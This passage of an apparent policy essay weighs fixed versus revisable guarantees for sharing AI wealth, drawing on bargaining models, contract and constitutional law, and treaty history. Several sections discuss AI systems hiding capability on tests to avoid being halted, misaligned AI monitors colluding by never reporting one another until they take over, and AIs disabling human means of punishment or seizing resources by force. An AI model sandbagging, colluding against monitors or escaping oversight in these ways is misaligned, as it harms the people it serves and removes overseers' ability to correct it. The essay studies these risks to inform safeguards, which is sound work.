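An AI that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself. Mohseni computed how often people would wastefully halt across a range of assumed second-round conditions. They halted in 65% of cases if the AI put no weight on their welfare, and in 86% at a weight of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means caring about nothing else. The rate was still 43% at 0.99 and fell to zero only at 0.998 and above. Moderate care made halting more common because it gave people a better first agreement, and so more to lose by going ahead. The percentages aren't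 forecasts, and the weights depend on the model's units, but the results suggest that guarantees would still be needed with a fairly well-meaning AI.

The threat to halt any AI known to be highly capable also gives a capable AI a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it wishes people well. Mohseni finds conditions under which every highly capable AI hides its ability, so people no longer get timely warning from the tests. Those who plan to demand a guarantee once AI looks dangerous may therefore be too late.

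### How good the fixed terms would be

Terms fixed early aren't necessarily generous. When people can halt, any binding split that gives them between 40 and 140 is better for both sides than a halt. Mohseni points out that the terms of a commitment must also be bargained over, with whatever power each party has at the time. An impatient and divided public might get 41 and be stuck with it. If people wait until they can no longer halt, the bottom of the range falls from 40 to 10, and the other side has little reason to promise them more.

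These figures also give a rough idea of how much misfit is tolerable. A fixed guarantee of 50 might turn out to be worth only 35 to people, perhaps because it pays them money when they need land. They would then have done better to halt, but they would still be much better off than with the 10 they would get by going ahead unprotected. The fixed guarantee is better than no protection until misfit destroys four-fifths of its value.

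Supporters of sunset clauses can fairly reply that 10 is an assumption. A public that keeps its votes and a working tax authority might win 45 at the review, along with better-designed terms. If so, fixing a guarantee that had fallen to 35 by then would have been a mistake. The two sides disagree mostly about how weak people will be, and much less about whether early drafters make errors.

Enforcement is a problem for both sides of this argument. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. Removing the review date doesn't solve this problem, and Mohseni warns that a commitment device may have to bind a party that can outthink whoever enforces it.

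### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Leverage is one reason to settle early. Another is that neither side yet knows who will come out ahead. Forethought illustrates its insurance comparison with a hypothetical deal between the United States and China. Each country believes it has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

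Forethought assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both countries should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give them 5,000 each.

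As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and the surplus from a deal shrinks. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 after each side has received the least it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
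| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides can accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance. Beyond that, only lopsided deals are possible.

Waiting for better information reduces the expected surplus even if one side is already ahead. If the leader's 95% chance of winning is equally likely to become 91% or 99%, the average surplus falls from 3,688 to about 3,256, because the surplus shrinks more at 99% than it grows at 91%. The leader may still be tempted to hold out, since its fallback improves on average as the odds resolve. Forethought argues that the weaker side can persuade it to settle by offering it more of the surplus now, which would leave both better off than waiting.

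Forethought considers a staged version, in which the first deal covers only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and the parties agree to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if their values changed or if they had relied on AI advice they didn't understand. But Forethought also warns that this approach could lead to terms that favor the stronger side and to a race before the deadline, and the table shows how serious these problems could be.

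Suppose the countries begin with an even split, and one of them has a 99% chance of winning when the split expires. That country will accept no less than 9,120, so the other can get no more than about 880 and might get close to 1. Over a longer horizon, most of the insurance that made the original deal attractive is gone.

A country can also gain a lot by racing to build up late in the deal, before the talks. If it improves its chance from 50% to 90%, the least it would accept rises from 100 to 3,981. That incentive may cause the deal to break down before it expires.

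These results depend heavily on both sides disliking risk. A party that valued every unit equally would value the original gamble at about 5,000, so it would gain nothing from an even split. An AI system with an open-ended goal or a company whose shareholders have spread their money across many firms might value units this way.

The argument from ignorance also applies less directly to the public than to rival companies or states. Rivals can insure each other by agreeing to tax the winner. The public isn't competing to become the dominant AI company and has no comparable prize to pool. It could benefit from such a tax if the companies agreed to pay the proceeds to everyone, but it would need votes, strikes or some other leverage to make them agree.

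### The danger of deciding too early

Forethought's main worry about its own proposal is that people may make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. It distinguishes this from bad luck, such as buying fire insurance and never having a fire, which loses money but isn't a mistake. People who sign away a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have may later see that their reasoning was poor from the start. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts because children may not understand what they are giving up. Adults may be in a similar position before an economic change they can barely picture, and they couldn't earn back what they had lost if nobody needed their work.

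This is a serious objection to fixed guarantees because people usually have to give something in return. In the example above, they get 50 by letting the transition to independent AI continue. They might be able to amend the 50 later, but they probably couldn't take back the permission. A review clause can't repair that mistake either, unless people keep the power to stop the transition until the review.

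One of several guardrails Forethought suggests is to admit only parties who can show they understand the deal. That could work for a private contract, although people would disagree about how strict the test should be. It is hard to see how it could work for a guarantee covering an entire population.

A voiding mechanism looks more useful. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not merely because they judged badly. Forethought would also allow an early deal to be undone if it became clear that a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. The parties might agree in advance to let a future AI model decide.

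A scheduled review lets the parties demand whatever their present strength can win, while such a voiding mechanism is supposed to allow challenges only on the ground that the original decision was unsound. A company couldn't escape the 20-in-100 formula just because it had become rich. This protection depends on who decides, and Forethought acknowledges how hard it is to separate a real mistake from later regret. If the judge is an AI model trained by one of the companies that pays, or one that shares the goals of the AI systems the guarantee is meant to restrain, the stronger side can use the voiding mechanism to renegotiate.

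Forethought also proposes a cap on how much anyone can stake, such as 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This is simpler to apply and limits the damage without requiring a judgment about anyone's wisdom. Under a 10% cap, a Russian citizen in the 1990s could have sold only a tenth of a voucher and would have kept the rest until its value was clearer. But if the cap also applied to what companies could promise, it would rule out the 20-in-100 formula.

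## The case for a fixed core with revisable details

A cap on stakes and a mechanism for voiding bad deals both keep most of an early agreement in force while limiting the harm from its mistakes. Supporters of a fixed core apply the same idea to the whole guarantee. In the 20-in-100 formula, they might fix a minimum share of 20% and the purpose of sharing AI's wealth with everyone, but allow changes to the definition of AI income, the payment method and the list of companies that have to pay.

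### Deciding later under standards set now

O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, looked for legal tools to do this in agreements made before advanced AI and meant to outlast its arrival. Because drafters can't write rules for outcomes they haven't thought of, he proposed that the parties agree to be bound by some decisions made under standards chosen beforehand, but only after advanced AI arrives and people know more. He described five ways to do this.

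The simplest arrangement is an option, in which one party keeps an offer open and the other decides later whether to accept. For example, a landowner might offer to sell some land for $5,000, and a buyer might pay $100 to keep that offer open for thirty days. The public could similarly hold an option to exchange its 20% of AI income for company shares at a price set now. This suits a party that expects to become weaker, because it could use the option in 2035 without winning another negotiation. But that party can only accept or decline the offer, so the drafters have to guess in advance roughly what people will want.

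Impossibility doctrines let a court release a party from a contract if some event destroys a basic assumption behind it. The party must not have caused the event, and higher costs are usually not enough. In a standard illustration, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate, and then the Suez Canal closes. The voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, but the shipowner still has to complete it. Treaty law has a similar doctrine for fundamental changes of circumstance, and O'Keefe cites a legal scholar's finding that nobody has ever used it successfully in court. An AI company that had helped to transform the economy would therefore struggle to escape its promise on these grounds. The doctrines would also do little for the public, because they mostly end obligations instead of replacing outdated entitlements with better ones.

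Contractual standards describe a duty in general terms, such as "best efforts". The party that owes the duty decides how to meet it, and a court can later decide whether it did enough. But courts need something to measure the conduct against. One US court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing industry had recognizable standards. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because nothing showed how much effort was enough. A duty to share AI's benefits "fairly" could fail for the same reason, especially in an economy too new to have established practices. Drafters could reduce this risk by specifying a benchmark, such as the food, housing and medical care that an average household could afford in the year of signing.

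Renegotiation leaves the decision to the parties once a stated event occurs. O'Keefe's example is a clause from Qatar's 1994 model agreement for oil and gas exploration. If a new law affected the contractor's finances, both sides had to negotiate in good faith toward an equitable solution that "maintains the economic equilibrium" of the agreement. The clause fixed the economic balance between the parties but let them change the terms that produced it.

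Suppose the 20-in-100 formula had such a clause, and a new accounting rule cut measured AI income from 100 to 50 without changing what the companies really earned. The public's payment would fall from 20 to 10. To restore the balance, the parties could raise the rate to 40% or go back to the old definition of income. The companies couldn't properly use the talks to demand a lower share merely because they had become more powerful.

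The clause's requirements would be less clear if AI income grew from 100 to 1,000. The public would probably say the original balance was a fifth, which would now be 200. The companies might say the purpose was to replace lost wages, which would still take only 20. Good faith wouldn't settle this, and O'Keefe notes that some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree.

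The last tool, third-party resolution, lets an outsider decide. The outsider could be an expert who settles a technical point, a board of experts who follow a project from its start, or an arbitrator who hears a dispute much like a judge. The parties can limit which questions the outsider may decide and under which rules. They usually shouldn't name an expert years in advance, because that person may have died or acquired a conflict of interest by the time they are needed. Naming an organization to choose the expert is safer, but if the guarantee is meant to last for decades, that organization must also survive and stay independent. O'Keefe acknowledges a large literature that criticizes arbitration as unfair to consumers and employees, which is a reason for caution if a few large companies make a promise to everyone else.

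### When one side becomes much stronger

Like Forethought, O'Keefe warns that renegotiation can go badly for a party whose bargaining power has fallen. He suggests that the original contract could make the stronger side pay heavily if talks fail. A company that could save 20 by letting the talks collapse would have no reason to do so if it then owed 30, provided someone could still collect the money.

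Shifts in power can also correct unfair terms. O'Keefe cites the contracts that companies from colonial powers obtained in the colonies, some of them extremely favorable to the companies. After independence, the new governments were in a stronger position and saw renegotiation as a legitimate part of ending colonial rule. A clause that froze the original balance would have preserved the injustice. A fixed core therefore makes sense only if the early bargain was reasonably fair, or at least fairer than the one people could expect later.

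When O'Keefe shared the report online, a commenter objected that making contracts easier to revise could make the long-run situation worse. The commenter thought that one agent or group would probably become dramatically more powerful soon after AGI is developed, and that everyone else would want to be confident that it would keep its earlier promises to share resources and not harm others. This concern applies both to AI systems with their own goals and to people who control AI.

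O'Keefe replied that his tools settle what the original agreement requires without changing it. He accepted that a powerful party could exploit the flexibility, and that this risk would sometimes outweigh the benefits. He thought flexibility could still be worthwhile where a rigid promise depended on an assumption unlikely to hold after AGI, as long as the parties had a strong enough procedure for settling the terms.

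The distinction between settling what a promise covers and changing it depends on the procedure for deciding disputed cases. If an independent arbitrator decides in 2040 that income from AI-designed medicines counts as AI income, the arbitrator is applying the promise to a case its drafters didn't foresee. But if the companies' own lawyers decide that it doesn't count, the public may lose as much as it would from an open cut in the rate. An arbitrator's independence would be little help against an AI system that nobody could compel to accept a ruling.

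### Making some terms harder to change than others

Constitutions often combine fixed and flexible parts by setting different amendment rules for each, which Dixon and Landau (2018) call tiering in *Tiered Constitutional Design*. Most provisions are fairly easy to amend, so a legislature can update details, but a few are very hard or impossible to amend.

Dixon and Landau object that a single, moderately difficult amendment rule, though it might seem simpler, could be too demanding for routine repairs but too weak to stop a leader from dismantling the courts. Making everything rigid is also risky, because people who can't amend a constitution may throw it out. Dixon and Landau cite Donald Lutz's study of thirty national constitutions, which found that countries were more likely to replace constitutions that were either very easy or very hard to amend. By the same reasoning, a legislature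 that couldn't correct an obviously broken definition of AI income might abandon the whole formula, including the part that worked.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is an example of tiering. Two-thirds of each house of parliament can amend most of it. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment affecting the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. Because the clause protects principles rather than exact wording, parliament can still revise many of the detailed rules that put those principles into practice.

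Even experts' accounts of where such a core ends can differ from the text. Article 79(3) names only Articles 1 and 20, but Dixon and Landau describe it as covering Articles 1 through 20, which would include a long list of individual rights.

Dixon and Landau would reserve the tier that is hardest to amend mainly for the "democratic minimum core", which is what a country needs to keep holding competitive elections. It includes free speech, independent courts, the right to form parties and limits on executive power. Applied to AI, their reasoning suggests that people's votes and access to courts may deserve stronger protection than the figure of 20, because a public that keeps its political power can fix a bad payment formula, while payments alone may not help it regain power it has lost. Each provision that drafters add to the core also becomes harder to fix.

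The core also makes it easier to reach agreement. In a post on the legal blog Balkinization (2022), Dixon notes that if a constitution is too easy to amend, people may be less willing to compromise because they expect to lose what they won. A company might likewise agree to new definitions every few years if the core also capped its total payments.

Drafters have to choose between precise rules and broad principles. A precise rule is easier to recognize but easier to get around. For example, a government that can't amend a right to free speech might weaken the courts and then use libel suits against its critics. Dixon and Landau cite the legal scholar Kim Scheppele's work on Hungary, where the ruling party defended each of its constitutional changes by pointing to something similar in another democracy. Scheppele argued that the combination greatly weakened checks on the government and made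 it very hard to vote out. A list of forbidden changes could miss that effect, whereas a court applying a broad principle could take it into account.

A precise rule may still be better at rallying the public. In 2017, allies of Paraguay's president tried to use the ordinary amendment process to let him run for a second term. The constitution explicitly required a constituent assembly, a body elected to write constitutional rules, for changes to the length of his mandate. The Senate went ahead anyway, but after large protests and pressure from the United States and the Catholic Church, the lower house rejected the proposal. Dixon and Landau recommend combining a broad principle, to catch unforeseen attacks, with a few precise rules whose violation is easy for people to see.

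### Entitlements that can rise but not fall

A one-way rule, which lets an entitlement rise but not fall, is a more flexible way to protect a minimum. The constitutions of Romania, Namibia, Moldova, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo prohibit amendments that reduce existing rights.

In the 20-in-100 formula, such a rule would protect the rate better than the payment. If the legislature can revise the definition of AI income so that it covers only 25 of the original 100, the public gets 5 even though the rate is still 20%. The drafters could prevent this by applying the one-way rule to the amount people receive. But a fixed amount might become too expensive if AI income fell, or buy too little if the price of land and energy rose. Any measure precise enough to offer protection can become outdated, but leaving details open may give someone a way to reduce the value of what is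 fixed.

Like permanent terms, one-way rules can make the original promise less generous. A company may refuse to pay 25% forever, even if it would pay that much during a boom if it could return to 20% afterward. A legislature might leave the rate at 20% for the same reason, even when it could easily afford a temporary increase.

It can be hard to decide whether a change strengthens or weakens a guarantee. Ecuador's constitution requires a constituent assembly for amendments that restrict rights. In 2014, when President Rafael Correa wanted to remove presidential term limits, the Constitutional Court allowed the change to go through the easiest amendment process, partly because it would expand people's rights to choose their leaders and politicians' rights to seek reelection. When Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted to bring the limits back, there was a serious possibility that the court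 would treat this as a restriction of rights and require a constituent assembly, which would have made the protection harder to restore than it had been to remove. Moreno scheduled a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in February 2018.

A similar dispute could arise if a future government let people sell their share of AI income for an immediate payment. The government could describe this as a new right, although people might sell for too little, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s. A later ban on the sales would then look like a restriction, and a one-way rule might block it.

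### The Paris Agreement as a test

The Paris Agreement combines a fixed purpose, revisable details and a one-way rule. Its purpose is to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own plan for reducing emissions and must submit a more ambitious one every five years. Other countries can criticize a weak plan but can't reject it, and no country is legally required to meet its target.

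The latest round of plans, which set targets for 2035 and were due in early 2025, has gone badly. According to a summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), only about two-thirds of all countries had produced new plans. To keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new plans would cut them by 11–15% even if countries carried them out in full.

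Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from its previous estimate. Current policies would lead to 2.7°C. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), countries at the annual UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 also failed to agree on a proposed pact.

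The Paris rule requires each new target to improve on the last but not by any particular amount. A country could raise a 20% cut to 21% and claim progress, even if the agreement's purpose required 45%. A rule that the public's share of AI income must rise at every review would also achieve little if the companies could choose the size of each increase. The drafters would need to tie the increases to the rule's purpose, for example by raising the share automatically as wages fell.

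Despite these results, the agreement may still have had an effect. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Climate change also differs from a promise between a strong party and a weak one, because every country has to bear costs for a benefit it shares with all the others. But low-lying island states need large emitters to keep their word and have little power over them. A public that AI companies no longer need would be in a similar position.

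The United States has twice avoided the one-way rule by leaving the Paris Agreement. A country can give notice only after it has been a party for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but it couldn't take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden won, and the country rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The three-year period had already passed, so the United States was out again about a year later.

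The first delay gave voters a chance to reverse the decision before the country had been out for long, but the second was too short to give them that chance. A treaty guaranteeing a share of AI income could therefore set an exit period longer than an election cycle and keep payments due throughout. This would help most if the stronger party were a government that still had to face voters. It would help less if AI systems or their owners gained enough power during the exit period that the next election no longer mattered.

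The Paris Agreement has kept 194 parties. Letting countries choose their own targets probably made it easier for so many to join and for the United States to return. The agreement appears to have been better at keeping countries involved than at getting them to set adequate targets.

### Who decides what the core means

Fixing a core assumes that its drafters can tell what deserves permanent protection, but their choices may reflect who was powerful at the time. The original US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the slave trade before 1808, as part of a bargain between states that had slavery and states that didn't. If AI companies have most of the influence over an early agreement, its core might protect their ownership of AI more firmly than the public's share of the income.

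Drafters can also protect the wrong kind of term. California lets voters amend the state constitution by popular initiative but requires the legislature's involvement in a more fundamental "revision". In 2009, its Supreme Court held that an initiative ending same-sex marriage was only an amendment, because it didn't substantially change the structure of government. Dixon and Landau think this gets the priorities backward, because popular initiatives can help reform institutions that politicians want to protect but are especially dangerous when a majority uses them against a vulnerable minority.

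*Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (*Philosophy and Social Criticism*, 2024) offers a partial answer, arguing that people have much less room for reasonable disagreement about the democratic minimum core than about ordinary constitutional rules. This seems plausible for free elections but is harder to extend to the economic part of an AI guarantee, because people who agree about democracy can still disagree about whether everyone deserves a fifth of AI income, enough to live on, or an equal share of everything.

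Even a well-chosen core needs someone to interpret it. Colombia's constitution let the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural errors, but in 2010 the court blocked a referendum that could have allowed President Álvaro Uribe a third consecutive term. It held that the change would replace fundamental principles of the constitution, and Uribe accepted the decision. Ecuador's constitution gave its court much clearer authority to protect the "fundamental structure" of the state, but Correa had extensive control over the judiciary, and the court let him avoid a referendum. In these two cases, the independence of the judges mattered more than the clarity of the rules.

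Judges can remove a protection without an amendment. Honduras had a one-term limit for presidents and a separate clause forbidding anyone to amend it. In 2015, the country's Supreme Court removed the limit anyway. A company or AI system able to influence the judges could defeat an unamendable guarantee without a vote, by persuading them that "everyone" meant current shareholders, or that cheap access to a chatbot counted as a share of the wealth.

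Dixon and Landau suggest that courts can make their interpretations more credible by comparing them with practice in other democracies. The Colombian court did this when it found that very few presidential systems allowed more than two four-year terms. Judges interpreting the first guarantee of a share in AI wealth would have no such record. The guarantee's drafters could help them by writing down the purpose of each protected term, with examples of changes that would violate it. For the 20-in-100 formula, one example could be a new definition of AI income that left the rate at 20% but cut the public's payment by three-quarters.

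## The case that enforcement matters more than wording

A judge's ruling on a protected term helps people only if the losing side obeys it, however clearly the drafters explained the term's purpose. Some skeptics think enforcement matters more than the choice between sunset clauses and entrenchment. In their view, a guarantee lasts only while the stronger party would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, whether the text calls it permanent or sets a review date. Someone who accepted this would worry less about whether the 20-in-100 formula should expire in 2040 than about who could make the companies pay in 2041.

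### Parchment barriers

In February 1788, Madison asked in *The Federalist 48* whether it was enough to mark out each branch's powers in a constitution and rely on "these parchment barriers". He thought the American states had already shown that it wasn't. Virginia's constitution required the legislature, executive and courts to be separate, but governors and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, so they were in no position to object when it decided cases that belonged in court.

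Pennsylvania's experience is closer to the problem of revisable guarantees, because its constitution contained a kind of review clause. Every seven years, voters elected a council of censors to inquire whether the government had respected the constitution. The council met on schedule in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that were meant to be fixed. Both factions on the council accepted most of these facts. But nobody had to act on the findings, and Madison wrote in *The Federalist 50* that he had never heard of them changing what the legislature did.

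### Why powerful people sometimes keep their promises

Presidents who command armies leave office after losing elections, which would be hard to explain if written limits were worthless. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) tried to work out why powerful people accept limits they could ignore. He starts from Hobbes's argument that a sovereign who can repeal any law isn't bound by law. Courts don't solve this problem, because judges have no army, which leaves the question of why the people with an army listen to them.

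Madison hoped to divide power among institutions whose members would have their own reasons to defend the constitution. But a majority strong enough to break a rule may also be strong enough to abolish the institution that enforces it. After the Federalists lost the election of 1800, they tried to keep some power through the courts. Jefferson's party repealed the law the Federalists had used and started impeaching Federalist judges.

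Levinson argues that people and governments often keep rules because doing so benefits them. A losing party may accept an election because it hopes to win the next one and because the alternative could be civil war. Governments repay lenders partly so that they can borrow again. People also adapt to the arrangements they have, and then resist changes that would waste that effort. Some policies give people a reason to defend them, as the US tax deduction for mortgage interest did for millions of homeowners. Eventually, people may stop thinking of a rule as something they could change.

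A payment to every household could gain support in the same way. By its tenth year, families would have planned around it, and a politician who proposed ending it would face opposition from almost everyone at once. This is a reason to prefer a guarantee with no expiry date, because a deadline every few years would keep unsettling the expectations that protect it. Madison made a similar point against Jefferson's wish for frequent constitutional conventions, warning in a passage Levinson cites that they would deprive the government of the respect that comes with age.

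Levinson also suggests that rules about who decides may last longer than rules about who gets what. Nobody knows exactly which decisions an institution will make, so each side can hope to win some of them. This would favor giving the public votes in AI companies over giving it a fixed payment. But Levinson questions one well-known version of the idea, in which British elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because nobody would have believed a promise to redistribute wealth. He asks why ordinary people would be strong enough to defend the vote if they were too weak to defend the payments.

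One possible source of enforcement is citizens acting together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits when doing so serves their own interest, which depends on whether citizens will react together to a violation.

Suppose the companies pay 10 to older voters and 10 to younger ones. They then stop paying the younger voters and give the older ones 2 extra, which saves the companies 8. A protest costs each group that joins 1, and it forces the companies to restore the old payments only if both groups join. The younger voters won't protest alone, because they would lose 1 for nothing. The older voters would lose 3 by joining, their bonus of 2 plus the cost of protesting, so they stay out and the companies keep the 8. The older voters have a reason to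 join only if they think they could be next and can count on the younger ones to protest for them in turn. To count on each other, both groups need to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation.

### Two promises in strong words

The Medicine Lodge Treaty of October 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche about as strong an amendment threshold as a drafter could write. They accepted a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, and the treaty gave them a veto over the later sale of any part of that land. A sale would be valid only if at least three-quarters of the adult men living there signed.

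The southern plains tribes had leverage in 1867. Their raids made settlement dangerous across much of the region, and fighting them was slow and expensive for the army. By the late 1870s, the army had defeated the last bands still fighting, commercial hunters had nearly wiped out the southern buffalo herd, and the tribes depended on government rations. The treaty had let them keep hunting outside the reservation only while there were enough buffalo to make it worthwhile, so the other party's hunters could end that right without any change to the text.

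In 1892, federal commissioners obtained 456 signatures on an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and open the rest, more than two million acres, to settlers. Many Kiowa and Comanche said the commissioners had misled the signers, and the Interior Department later reported that fewer than three-quarters of the men appeared to have signed. Congress enacted an altered version in 1900 without asking the tribes to approve the changes. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but settlers moved in during 1901 while the case was pending.

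The Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* in 1903. It held that Congress had full power over tribal land, could override a treaty, and must be presumed to have acted in good faith. The Court refused to let the treaty's three-quarters consent clause limit Congress, and its ruling didn't depend on any vagueness in the clause. Congress could also have overridden a clause requiring two-thirds or unanimous consent.

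In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and keep its own laws, rights and freedoms, and that these policies would remain unchanged for 50 years after the handover in 1997. The two governments registered the declaration as a treaty with the United Nations but gave no court the power to enforce it.

In 2019, a Hong Kong bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China set off months of huge protests, some violent. On June 30, 2020, China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. It allows mainland authorities to take over some cases and gives Beijing the final say on what the law means. In March 2021, Beijing rewrote the election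 rules. Hong Kong's legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, but the number directly elected by voters fell from 35 to 20, and a new committee began screening every candidate.

The Chinese government denies that it broke a promise. A foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document that no longer had any practical significance, and Chinese officials maintain that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since the handover. They describe the policies in the declaration as China's own. They say the security law filled a gap that Hong Kong had left open for more than 20 years, affects only a small minority, and restored the order on which the city's separate system depends. They also say the election rules keep government in the hands of "patriots". Critics point to the prosecution of opposition politicians and the closure of the newspaper *Apple Daily*.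 The British government declared in March 2021 that China was in ongoing breach of the treaty.

The skeptics can cite either account. If the critics are right, a 50-year promise failed in its 23rd year, even though it had no review clause. If Beijing is right, people in Hong Kong had badly misunderstood what the words protected, and no outside court could have corrected them in time.

Hong Kong, like the Kiowa and Comanche, had become less important to the stronger party. Its economy was about 18% of the size of China's in 1997 but less than 3% by 2020. Beijing therefore probably had less to lose from a confrontation, although the protests were the immediate cause and Beijing still valued the city as a place to raise foreign money. We can't tell from these two cases how often strongly worded promises fail, because promises that a stronger party quietly keeps attract much less attention.

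In both cases, the stronger party was a government, and a government could do the same to a guarantee of AI income. If the AI companies gained enough influence over a legislature, they could get the 20-in-100 formula repealed without breaking the law.

### What an AI system would lose by breaking its promise

For AI systems with goals of their own, Mohseni gives the skeptical view a more exact form. If an AI cares nothing for people, they can keep the standard of living they had before AI only if

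share people need < AI's dependence on people + cost people can impose.

Dependence is what the AI would lose without human cooperation, and both terms on the right are fractions of its full output. If their sum is less than the share people need, the AI would do better to break any promise of that share than to keep it.

The inequality has no term for the wording of the guarantee. A permanent clause and a clause with a review date are worth the same unless one of them changes what people need or what the AI would lose. Once the AI no longer depends on people, the guarantee's security depends entirely on the losses they can impose on the AI. Mohseni points out that the relationship is then no longer mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without people. The AI would also have a good reason to disable whatever people could use to punish it.

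The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a law accepted by both people and AI systems could protect people in this situation, and that they could live on income from what they own. Mohseni accepts that such a law would work if it still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. But somebody would have to enforce it, and Mohseni argues that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer", meaning the question of whether an AI's goals match what people want. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the law works through a constraint built into the AI itself, that constraint is a form of alignment.

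Using AI to police AI can work for a while and then fail suddenly. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned system leaves people 20% of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch 80% of the misaligned systems and take half of what each one has, so misaligned systems lose 40% on average. That is more than the 20% they save by leaving people nothing, so they die out. Now suppose the monitors come from the same population and the misaligned ones never report anyone. When half the systems are misaligned, the average loss falls to 20%, and beyond that point the misaligned systems take over, even if the law has not changed.

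If the stronger party is a company, the enforcers are courts, tax officials and, ultimately, voters. They are easier to keep independent than a population of AI monitors, but their independence can also be in doubt. For example, a tax authority that audited AI companies with software bought from those companies would depend on the firms it was supposed to check.

### Whether trade can do the enforcing

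Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The law currently treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner can delete it at will. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have a strong reason to resist, and people would have a strong reason to strike first.

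Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and AI systems as a game in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. They conclude that nobody can credibly promise not to destroy the institutions that enforce promises.

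However, courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each will have earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force. Neither side would want to attack as long as it expected the trading to continue.

Whether repeated trade can keep the peace depends on how the parties value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But even an endless series of trades may not be enough. At a discount rate of 5% a year, weekly trades worth 3 each, continued forever, are worth only a little over 3,000 today, so attacking to gain 5,000 would still be the better choice. Daily trades of the same size would be worth more than 20,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show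 that trade must be large and frequent enough to outweigh what either side could seize by attacking.

The two researchers are much less hopeful about rights that benefit only one side. They argue that a ban on deleting AI systems wouldn't be credible by itself, because people would gain by withdrawing it later. The 20-in-100 formula has the same weakness, since it takes 20 from the companies each year and gives them nothing in return. By this reasoning, people would be safer if each year's payment also bought the companies something they still needed, such as that year's permits for data centers.

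Salib and Goldstein admit the most important limit, which is that once AI systems have bought the resources they want from people, trade can continue only if human work is still worth something to the AI systems. If it isn't, their best strategy is again to take what people have. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it faced no real risk in a conflict and gained nothing from trade.

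They think human work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect, even if AI becomes better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them faster herself, because her time is worth more elsewhere. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, it would compete with people for something they need to live, and might do better by letting them starve.

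By Mohseni's reasoning, being useful isn't enough if people's work adds less to the AI's output than they need to live on. The disagreement is therefore about how much human work will be worth. Salib and Goldstein make a good case that it could be worth something for a long time, but they don't show that it would be worth enough to keep people as well off as before.

Some of their other proposals would protect people even if it weren't. People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if they were about to lose a conflict. This would harm AI systems greatly and people much less, raising the cost that people can impose in Mohseni's inequality. The protection would depend on who controlled the system and whether AI could disable it first.

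### How wording can raise the cost of a breach

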